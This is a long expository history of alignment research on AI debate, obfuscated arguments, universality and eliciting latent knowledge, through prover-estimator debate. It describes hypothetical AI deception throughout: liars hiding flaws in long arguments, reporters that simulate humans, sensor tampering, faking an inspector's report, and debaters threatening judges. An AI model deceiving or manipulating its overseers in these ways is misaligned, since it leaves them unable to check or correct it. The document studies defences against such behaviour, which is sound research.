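Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" had two possible meanings, and the debater used whichever one defended the step being challenged. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.

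With enough space, the honest debater could explain the ambiguity. But each debater had only 250 characters for the supporting claims in a round, and a judge who sees one small dispute at a time may never see the two meanings together. Any method that breaks an argument into small pieces, including meta-execution, is therefore vulnerable to ambiguity.

The researchers first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but debaters can't prepare for every question an opponent might ask. After a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss, the researchers adopted cross-examination instead. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to anything that has happened since.

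In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge a contradiction. The questioning happens out of the judge's sight, so it takes almost none of the judge's time.

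Because nobody can save a copy of a person, the researchers let human debaters go back to an earlier round if an answer surprised them, and relied on both sides not to abuse this. They also designed a version for teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the question, but they hadn't tried it when they wrote about it.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which covers questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, provided that a computer with enough time could check every step. A debater can claim to have such a proof without writing it down. The opponent can then question separate copies of the debater about different parts of the proof to test whether the parts are consistent, as a detective questions two suspects in separate rooms. The researchers now hoped that debate could teach a system to answer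 honestly whenever an argument for the right answer existed, however long, provided that a person could understand each step.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes ran into the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was fairly sure that without friction the distances would be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed and seemed to show that one pipe had the higher pressure. She believed this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was the mistake.

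Barnes and Christiano called this kind of argument obfuscated in *Debate update* (December 2020). Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few bad steps are enough to invalidate the argument, but it is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A judge can't reject every long argument of this kind, because an honest debater may need one too. When that happens, the liar can claim that the honest argument must contain a mistake that is too difficult to find. The judge then sees the same exchange whichever side is honest. To win, the honest debater would have to convince the judge that any real mistake in the honest argument would have been found. This may be possible for a one-page proof, but it is much harder for a long argument about ice, water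 and air.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't itself prime. The honest debater cites such a test and a proof that the test works. The liar says that the number is prime, picks some number X, and argues that

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X, and
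- it has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If they could always tell which claim to attack, they would find one of the secret factors after about a thousand rounds of halving the range. The liar can also claim that the proof of the test contains a mistake, but that they don't know where it is.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think that this example would defeat a real debate. The proof of the test is much easier to check than the number is to factor, and the honest debater could probably convince a judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find. They gave another construction, in formal logic, that has no obvious difference of this kind between the two sides.

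### One false step in 1,024

Suppose the liar wants to defend a false claim, F. They choose a statement, A, that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can prove or disprove. They then make two claims, that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second claim is false exactly when the first is true. One of the two claims must therefore be false, but neither debater knows which.

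The liar can then split each of these claims in a similar way. To defend a claim P, they choose another unknown statement, B, and make two new claims, "if B, then P" (written B → P) and "if B → P, then P". Together these imply P. The truth of the two new claims depends on P and B as follows.

| P | B | B → P | (B → P) → P |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
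| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. The number of claims doubles each round, so after ten rounds an argument for a false claim has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final steps. Exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The debate follows a single line of argument, so the honest debater has to guess between two claims ten times. On average, they reach the false step in one debate out of 1,024. The other 1,023 debates end at a true step, which the judge correctly accepts.

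A judge would have to check 512 of the 1,024 steps for an even chance of finding the false one. If a debater uses the same method to defend a true claim, all 1,024 steps are true. A judge who starts out thinking the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then finds that one random step is correct, should therefore raise the probability that the claim is true to only about 50.02 per cent. Ten more rounds of splitting would hide the false step among more than a million.

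The problem is less serious when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If it took at least 100 bad steps out of the 1,024 to make the conclusion wrong, checking 30 steps at random would find a bad one more than 95 per cent of the time when the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument if it was small or robust in this way, but they thought that many important decisions depended on arguments that were neither.

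### The same trick in ordinary language

A judge would notice something odd about a chain of nested "if" statements, so Barnes and Christiano described how to do the same thing in ordinary language. The liar chooses a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support the answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, the liar either is defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

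Barnes and Christiano said they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They looked for features that would distinguish these arguments from honest ones and found none that worked. An obfuscated argument doesn't match the way anyone actually reached the conclusion, but an honest expert may also have to argue differently for a lay judge, who doesn't share the expert's intuitions. An obfuscated argument is also long and needs every step to be right, but the same was true of their honest arguments. Two of the honest arguments already had about 20 to 30 claims, with much of the argument still missing. In one of them, judges often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final step for the honest side to win, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

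One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the other side's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems and sensing that this approach gets messy. That feeling is hard to justify to someone who hasn't solved any. Wei Dai's translator had the same problem, since an expert can know that something is wrong without being able to put the reason into words or break it into small steps.

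The construction proves that obfuscated arguments can exist, but the evidence that they are a problem in practice is weaker. In 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that she and her colleagues hadn't firmly established the practical problem by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged from them that a debater could become good at producing them with practice, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It was still unknown how often a trained system would find a convincing obfuscated argument.

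### What debaters with limited time can prove

The PSPACE theorem is consistent with this, because an honest debater with unlimited computing power could settle every unknown statement and identify the false step. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best moves might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a liar could create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, and make it look like honest play.

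They had never expected unlimited debaters. They hoped that a well-trained system would have shortcuts for problems that would take a person an astronomical number of steps, and could use them to find flaws in equally long arguments. But a shortcut may show that a conclusion is false without showing which step is mistaken. Barnes knew from conservation of energy that the argument about the pipes must be wrong, which didn't help her find the error.

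An honest debater that can do only a polynomial amount of work can, in general, find flaws only in arguments it could check within that limit. Such arguments are short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano said that debate could then essentially be trusted only for problems in a class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who may be lying, writes down a proof. Arthur, an ordinary computer that can toss coins, reads it and decides whether to accept it, with a small chance of error.

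The hope had been that people could trust a conclusion if there was any argument for it with understandable steps, even one too long for anyone to write down. In MA, someone has to be able to write down the whole argument, so the two debaters might as well hand in complete proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human check every step. A reader proposed a similar scheme in which the debaters write out their arguments at the start and quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but wouldn't go beyond MA.

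Debate is still useful because a machine can write and check arguments that are far too long for an unaided person. But the arguments have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system. A system may have learned from millions of examples that a certain kind of bridge tends to fail, yet be unable to support that conclusion with an argument that small.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later tried to design a protocol around such a restriction. The other was to find a reason to trust what a system had learned from data without arguing every case, which was the aim of a proposal called learning the prior.

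### Amplification without an opponent

Barnes and Christiano believed that the problem also limited iterated amplification. Barnes explained why in a short reply to a reader under *Debate update*. In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. Without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions, people can't always tell a bad split that leads to a wrong answer from a good split that leads to a right one. Barnes planned to write more, but a reader who later looked for the longer explanation couldn't find it.

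This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the person in the loop asks whether a new tram line will pay for itself, and splits the question into forecasts for 1,024 groups of passengers. If the model can't forecast one group but gives a plausible figure anyway, the total may be wrong even though almost every subanswer is right.

Obfuscated arguments are arguably a worse problem for amplification than for debate. In a debate, the honest side knows that the conclusion is false and can say so even if it can't find the flaw, whereas an ordinary amplified group has no member whose job is to object.

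### When the judge makes no mistakes

The judge of an obfuscated argument follows the instructions, reads the final step carefully and reaches the correct verdict on it. The dishonest debater still wins, and training rewards the lie. Because the judge cooperates throughout, an obfuscated argument isn't an attack in Christiano's sense.

Most defences proposed since 2016 were meant to stop overseers from reacting badly to something they read. Splitting inputs into tiny pieces, testing a hundred million questions and choosing more careful judges can make bad reactions rarer, but would not remove an obfuscated argument, because it involves no bad reaction. A perfect judge who could check only one of the 1,024 steps would do no better than the paid workers who passed the screening test. Langlois had raised the closest earlier objection, that a group could run a harmful program even though each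 worker took only harmless steps.

In 2016, Christiano had found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument that would survive every level of review. An obfuscated argument survives almost any review that people could feasibly carry out, though a review of every step would catch it.

Manipulation also remained a problem. Barnes told Filan that the experiments and the theory had basically assumed that judges would follow their instructions. But a debater might tell the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they choose its answer. If the judge gives in, the rules about claims, payments and cross-examination no longer determine the outcome. She hoped that short statements and people watching for suspicious forms of persuasion would help, but she and her colleagues hadn't yet thought much about how real judges would behave under such pressure.

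## From checking arguments to eliciting latent knowledge, 2019 to 2026

A judge who ignores every threat and checks every step correctly can still approve a disastrous plan if the AI that proposed it knows something the judge doesn't. Christiano had been asking how to stop overseers from reacting badly to what they read, but from 2019 he wrote more and more about how to make sure they knew whatever the AI knew.

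### Knowing at least as much as the model

In 2019, Christiano tried to define such an overseer in *Towards formalizing universality*. He had earlier called an overseer universal if enough copies, working together, could become arbitrarily smart. His new property, ascription universality, requires the overseer to be better informed than a particular program, whatever beliefs you might reasonably ascribe to that program.

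You can ask the overseer what it believes, but a program may not answer questions, so you have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program will give up a pawn to gain three moves, you might say it believes that a pawn is worth three moves. You could also treat the same program as an attempt to play like a human, and infer beliefs about what people would do. The overseer has to do better than the program on every reasonable reading. Christiano couldn't say exactly which readings are reasonable, but he wanted to exclude those in which the interpreter does the hard thinking.

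"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because even true evidence moves some beliefs in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defined it from the point of view of a third party, such as you. Suppose the overseer predicts that a tram line will carry 30,000 passengers a day and the program predicts 40,000. If you hear both figures and still expect about 30,000, you think the overseer has already taken account of anything useful in the program's figure. The overseer dominates the program if you would trust it in this way about every quantity, whatever else you learned about the two sets of beliefs. If 𝔼 stands for your expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the program's, the condition is

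𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs.

No fixed overseer can dominate every program, since someone can always write a more sophisticated program. Christiano let the overseer's resources grow with the program's complexity, ideally to only slightly more than the program itself uses. If the program is a neural network, the overseer might also examine its training data and internal workings.

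If you trust the overseer in this sense and the program forms a plan to trick it, you don't expect the plan to succeed, but you may be wrong. Christiano accepted that the definition supports only conclusions such as "Google's engineers believe their AI serves its users reasonably well", and users with different beliefs might disagree.

He was still worried about security. He didn't think any of his proposed overseers would be universal if people could receive arbitrarily complex messages, because such messages would probably make people behave badly. He imagined limiting what people read, but added that a team might need further protection, since it could behave badly even if its members never saw anything strange. Langlois had made much the same point in 2018.

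Limiting what people read also conflicts with the definition of universality. A translator may have knowledge that they can use only on whole sentences. An overseer who reads only fragments lacks that knowledge, so the overseer isn't universal from the translator's point of view. Christiano suggested judging the restricted overseer from a similarly restricted point of view, but he saw that this would require showing that the restricted point of view was good enough to rely on.

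### What a model learns from data

One of his examples anticipated the problem he would later work on. In it, training produces a program that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. Two people, Alice and Bob, are in the room, and the program arguably has detailed beliefs about them, although nothing in it is labelled "Alice". To share those beliefs, the overseer has to find a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. Christiano hoped the overseer could search for such rules and keep those that explained something it already knew about the room.

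In 2020, Barnes and Christiano set out the practical aim that a model recommending a plan because of its predicted consequences should also report those consequences to people. Training tends to work against this when nobody can check the answer, because it rewards whatever sounds plausible to the supervisors. Christiano used the term "inaccessible information" for information a model has but people can't check or easily train it to report.

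Barnes and Christiano thought there were broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step or by generalising from data. Debate suits knowledge that someone can set out as an argument, though obfuscated arguments limit it even there. They thought theory or machine-learning experiments would probably be more useful than further debates between people for finding out when to trust what models learn from data.

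Their best idea for using such knowledge was learning the prior, which developed into a method called imitative generalisation. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. Imitative generalisation looks for a change in a person's beliefs that would let the person predict the data well, whereas ordinary training looks for a network that predicts the data well. If the data are records of bridge failures, the method might find that people predict them best after accepting a note about how a certain kind of joint corrodes. It also considers how plausible people find the note, so it should reject an absurd rule that happens to fit the records. People could then use the note to answer questions that the records don't cover.

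This requires a second model, which predicts what a person with AI assistance would conclude after accepting each possible change. The search can then try many changes without asking a person about each one. The approach also assumes that people can understand the winning change well enough to reason with it.

### A diamond behind a camera

By 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI and was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a long analysis of the remaining problem. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, called the problem central to alignment.

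*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them.

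The video can look fine even after the diamond has been stolen. Some sequence of actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera, it in some sense knows about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge.

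More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want the owner to have to keep installing sensors to stay ahead of their own security system. Sending someone to look isn't a complete solution either, because in the worst case the AI could disable the visitor and write the visitor's report itself.

Their solution was to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People don't know the right answers in the hardest cases, so they can train it on simple ones instead, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it stays honest when the cases get harder.

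### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either a direct translator, which puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief hangs a perfect photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. In the simple training cases, people always know what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score.

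Christiano and colleagues made the difference more precise by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts whose links show how some facts affect the probability of others. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. The human's net might have one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator fills in that entry by checking what the predictor's net records about points in space. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and reasons as the human would.

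Mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator, because it copies them and the direct translator doesn't. If people label a billion examples and get one in a million wrong, they produce a thousand examples that reward the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues set these errors aside for the time being. They thought there were several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them, including AI critics that point out how a person might be wrong. But training could produce the human simulator even if every answer were right.

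They looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method of training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder must then argue that the example is inconsistent, argue that the training would still work, or propose another method.

### Better-informed people

One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a human might think of. The operator exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the video is genuine. Training on the operator's answers would penalise a reporter that simulates this observer.

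The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator. Later, the AI might tamper with the camera by using a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulated observer would miss the tampering.

The next proposal, which includes amplification and debate, is to use AI assistants to improve what people know. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods worked as well as anyone could hope, so that the assistants did science much faster than humans can and honestly explained what they found. With their help, a person could operate the vault in more sophisticated ways and correctly label many more cases.

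They named their counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent is the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Their argument was more cautious than the name. They wrote that either gradient descent or science might be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge, and that they saw no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Explaining everything the vault's AI knew could therefore plausibly take much more computation than training the AI.

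Christiano and colleagues used protein folding as an analogy. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, might take much less computation to train than a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does. They wanted a solution that needed only slightly more computation than an AI trained without safeguards. If explanation took a hundred times as much, developers would have a strong incentive to skip it. Within that limit on computation, a reporter could simulate the best-informed person possible and still miss any tampering that relies on knowledge that person lacks.

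Christiano and colleagues assumed that the problems of bad arguments, corrupted workers and flaws that neither debater can find had all been solved, so this counterexample doesn't depend on any of them. It also doesn't show that real systems will surpass assisted humans. The researchers acknowledged that someone could still defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

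Imitative generalisation addresses it by using gradient descent to find the ideas that people should adopt. The breaker replies that there may be an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world, and the best predictions may come from one with no diamonds or robbers in it. Someone who adopted that ontology could predict the video very well but might be unable to say whether the diamond had gone.

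Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the computer code for the universe, along with a program that turns its output into a video. People could examine the code as it ran and might work out in a few years which parts corresponded to familiar objects, even if writing the code would have taken them tens of thousands of years. But nobody had described how they would recognise the correct match. This is the problem of Alice, Bob and the atoms again. Christiano and colleagues called it ontology identification and credited researchers at MIRI with earlier work on it.

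### Making honesty the easier answer

If the two reporters score equally well, penalising complexity might still lead training to favour the honest one. The dishonest reporter, a human simulator, needs a model of everything a person would consider, while the honest one, a direct translator, seems to need only a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of the person stays the same size. If the simulator needs ten million parameters and the dictionary needs one for every hundred in the predictor, the simulator is simpler once the predictor has more than a billion parameters.

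Another idea was to reward reporters for using facts that the predictor works out early, since it should work out that the diamond has been stolen before it works out every later frame of the video. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this too. Suppose a competent thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, a reporter can work out that the owner will never learn of a theft, but not yet whether there will be one, so the quickest answer that satisfies the owner is that the diamond is safe.

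Christiano and colleagues found it harder to rule out the strategy of comparing the reporter's answers across many situations. If the same theft occurs in two videos but leaves a visible clue in only one, a reporter that mentions the theft only where the clue is visible is probably simulating a human. To avoid detection, it would need to give false answers that are consistent across randomly chosen cases, which might be harder than answering truthfully. Cross-examination in debate relies on a similar difficulty. They suspected that a reporter could always find some consistent set of false answers, but they described their argument as far from conclusive.

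An appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers what to do if handed a powerful AI with little preparation. It proposes training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. In Christiano's 2016 vote, two good agents were supposed to outvote one bad one. Here, a single dissenter can stop the plan, because a failed reporter has most likely become a human simulator, which says what a human would say. A reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised has therefore probably found something. This reasoning fails if training encourages any reporter to sound alarming or to disagree for the sake of it.

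They would also push amplification and debate as far as possible, so these methods remained part of their practical plan despite failing the worst-case test.

### The human who could still be manipulated

The game between builder and breaker closely resembles Christiano's 2016 search for obstructions to security amplification. ELK kept the same strict standards and the same concern that an overseer's evidence might be false.

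The magic phrase of 2016, though, made a worker stop cooperating, whereas a faked video leaves the overseer cooperative and sensible but with a false belief about a diamond. Telling the overseer the truth is enough to fix this. It may not help with someone who has been talked into sabotage, because they may already know all the relevant facts.

Christiano and colleagues discussed manipulation mainly in the appendices. In one footnote, they conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person uncertain about anything. They imagined that something like amplification or debate would protect people from this, but said they wouldn't go into the details.

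Another appendix deals with manipulation over a longer period. Christiano and colleagues wanted to show how a powerful AI could act on people's wishes if it honestly answered simple questions. You would look at possible versions of yourself tomorrow, ask whether each was safe and well, and choose which to trust with the next decision, so you would not have to judge the distant future yourself. That version would choose a successor in the same way. After many steps, someone much wiser than you might be able to judge what should happen in the long run.

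The weak point is that a person can seem well after someone has manipulated them. Christiano and colleagues imagined a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants to maximize the number of paper clips in the world. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides to devote their life to making paper clips. ELK in the form they studied wouldn't warn the viewer, because it covers only straightforward questions about things people already understand, such as whether a person on camera is alive. An influence that works in a way nobody understands would look like chance.

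Christiano and colleagues proposed comparing the person you became after seeing an advertisement with the person you would have become after seeing others. If you would have been equally happy to watch any of a thousand advertisements, and only one would leave you interested in paper clips, the AI should distrust that one. Nobody would have to understand how the advertisement worked, but the AI would have to predict what would have happened in situations that never arose. Christiano and colleagues thought this might remain an open problem even if ELK were solved.

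Taking an average can also go wrong when nobody is manipulating anyone. If most possible mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, an average over them would make madness the normal result of thinking. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted the AI to favour conditions like those people are adapted to. They regarded the problem as a general one of rapid change, not part of alignment, and thought an AI could probably handle it by being cautious. Wei Dai had raised the same concern about unfamiliar surroundings in 2018.

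### Why the old names disappeared

A copy of Christiano's 2016 post on security appeared on a discussion forum in February 2019. A commenter later asked there why people rarely talked about security amplification or meta-execution any more. A search of the forum had found one passing mention of either term in the previous three years. The comment probably dates from 2022 or later, because an earlier search would also have found the copy and the post that followed it, which was about meta-execution.

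The questioner suggested that people might no longer think the problem important, that they might find it too hard and have no new ideas, or that there might be too many approaches for too few researchers. One person, speaking only for themselves, replied that the method sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. Yudkowsky and Langlois had made the same objection in 2018. That objection may explain why some people lost interest, but neither the question nor the reply is evidence of why Christiano changed direction.

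Christiano had already written, without giving a reason, that meta-execution couldn't work on its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the clearest statement of his later priorities. It says the Center concentrated on ELK because he had spent some time exploring possible obstacles to debate and amplification, and now thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if both methods worked. A footnote gives examples of that earlier thinking, including security amplification and reliability amplification.

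This was a judgement about which problem was hardest. Christiano didn't claim to have solved the older problems or shown that they couldn't arise. He and his co-authors wrote that amplification and debate still faced many potential problems, and that there might be no viable way to train the assistants safely. They assumed that this training would succeed so that they could study what came next. Researchers who focused on ELK would therefore have had little reason to mention security amplification, even if they still thought amplification needed it.

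In a 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano described a disaster that fits this change of emphasis. He expected the world to drift off course as people understood less and less of what was happening. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing comes of them, and never learns whom to hold responsible. He also mentioned manipulation as one way an AI might respond if people tried to regain control. Separately, he feared that AI would change how people think about what they want, leaving them content with a result they would earlier have rejected.

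The lack of discussion may not reflect a lack of interest. Rohin Shah, who edited a widely read newsletter on alignment, and Evan Hubinger both considered universality one of the most exciting research ideas of recent years, but it too attracted hardly any published discussion. Christiano's posts were dense, and each relied on the ones before it. Few people besides him had used the terms "security amplification" and "reliability amplification", so they could easily disappear once he started writing about something else.

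### ELK in 2025 and 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of a major advance within a year at 25 per cent. Nobody appears to have published a training method that the breaker can't defeat.

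Other groups took up the problem, including EleutherAI, which develops and studies open language models. Its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes the most common way of finding out what a model knows as some variation on asking it. But a human simulator would give reassuring answers to such questions. Christiano and colleagues had already raised this concern about language models, whose answers might only predict what a person would say rather than express what the model has worked out.

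Many researchers try to avoid the problem by examining a network's internal workings directly. If one artificial neuron showed whether the diamond was in the room, nobody would need to train a reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was closely related to theirs and would face the same difficulty in hard cases. When a familiar idea corresponds to a very complicated pattern in a network, a researcher who searches long enough may find a pattern that merely fits their expectations.

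Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter might answer that the diamond is there at ten and again at eleven because the predictor contains a link between those two facts. A human simulator gives the same two answers because it has searched for a story a person would accept. A method that could trace such reasons might tell the two apart, but the researchers admitted they couldn't yet define what a reason is.

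By 2025, the Center's agenda included estimating the probability of behaviour so rare that ordinary testing would miss it. Someone who understood why a network behaves as it does might be able to calculate how often it will fail without waiting for a failure. David Matolcsi critiqued this work in "Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation", published in May 2025.

That would help with one difficulty from 2016, since even a test of a hundred million random questions could miss a rare attack. A reliable estimate could show that such inputs exist, but it would not make them harder for an attacker to find.

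## Attempts to repair debate, 2023 to 2026

Barnes and Christiano had shown in 2020 that a liar could win a debate with an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw neither debater could find. While Christiano's group studied what a model knows, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power would still win. Their first attempt, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids obfuscated arguments by making the debaters write everything down.

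### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task takes. The three researchers modelled human judgement as an oracle, in complexity theory a black box that answers a question in one step. Human answers are expensive, so the judge should need very few of them.

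Suppose an AI has to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Following its instructions takes 10,000 steps, some of which call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has clear methodological flaws. Alice writes down all 10,000 steps and predicts what a person would decide at each one. Bob reads them and points to a step he thinks is wrong. A person checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

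The number of human judgements stays constant regardless of the task's length. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, even if the liar uses far more. The method also works when people don't always give the same answer. Alice then predicts how likely each answer is, and the two debaters toss a weighted coin to choose one. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks for several human answers and checks the prediction against them.

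In doubly-efficient debate, a liar can't hide a flaw, because every step is simple enough for a person to judge and Bob can check them all. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that debate could be trusted for arguments short enough to write out in full. Doubly-efficient debate means such arguments take very little work to judge, but it doesn't extend debate to longer ones. A programmer defending a large piece of software would have to explain how every part works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection in advance.

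### How obfuscation comes back

An AI may have shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose an AI, Alice, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. Alice could instead write down the 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and explain only that one, which takes 2,000 steps in all. With five levels of explanation, she would write 5,000 steps instead of 10¹⁵.

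This saving depends on Bob choosing the right step. Alice can include steps that neither of them can evaluate and invent the answers. Bob may know that one of her answers is wrong but would have to ask about all of them to be sure of finding it, as with the ranges of possible factors of the 617-digit number.

The researchers considered letting Bob test whether Alice could answer such questions. He could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain the factors. Since he chose the primes, he would know whether her answer was right. For this to work in general, Bob must invent questions that he can answer and that look just like the disputed one. For some problems in cryptography, inventing a question together with its answer is as hard as solving one. The fresh copy might also say that it doesn't know. The researchers found no general solution to these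 difficulties and turned to a different protocol.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025, Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice chooses which subclaim to examine next, a choice her opponent made in earlier versions of debate.

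The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted random process marks each subclaim true or false, using Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance, such as "most of them must be true", turns the marks into a verdict on the claim.
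5. Alice gains or loses points according to whether the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted. Bob's score changes by the opposite amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

The payoff in each round is

s(v − p),

multiplied by a weight that grows from round to round. Here p is Bob's earlier probability, v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Alice also receives a small payment at the start, which is larger on average when Bob's first probability favours her answer.

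### Why hiding a flaw no longer pays

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In the old kind of debate, Bob had to guess, so he would find the false one only one time in ten.

Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent and add that exactly one of them is false, which makes the probability of the main claim zero. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim for a person to judge and says that Bob's figure is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. The tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

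0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she says that the figure is too high, the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues, uses this protocol and explains that obfuscation used to let a dishonest debater force a draw, while the new payoffs are meant to make it a losing strategy.

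Real arguments don't usually divide into ten equally suspicious subclaims, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities. Their proof starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has any way of telling these estimates from the truth on average, the proof uses it to correct them. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell the difference. Bob's estimates may still be wrong, but Alice can't exploit the errors.

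Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only limited computation beyond Alice's. Developers would have to find him another way during training.

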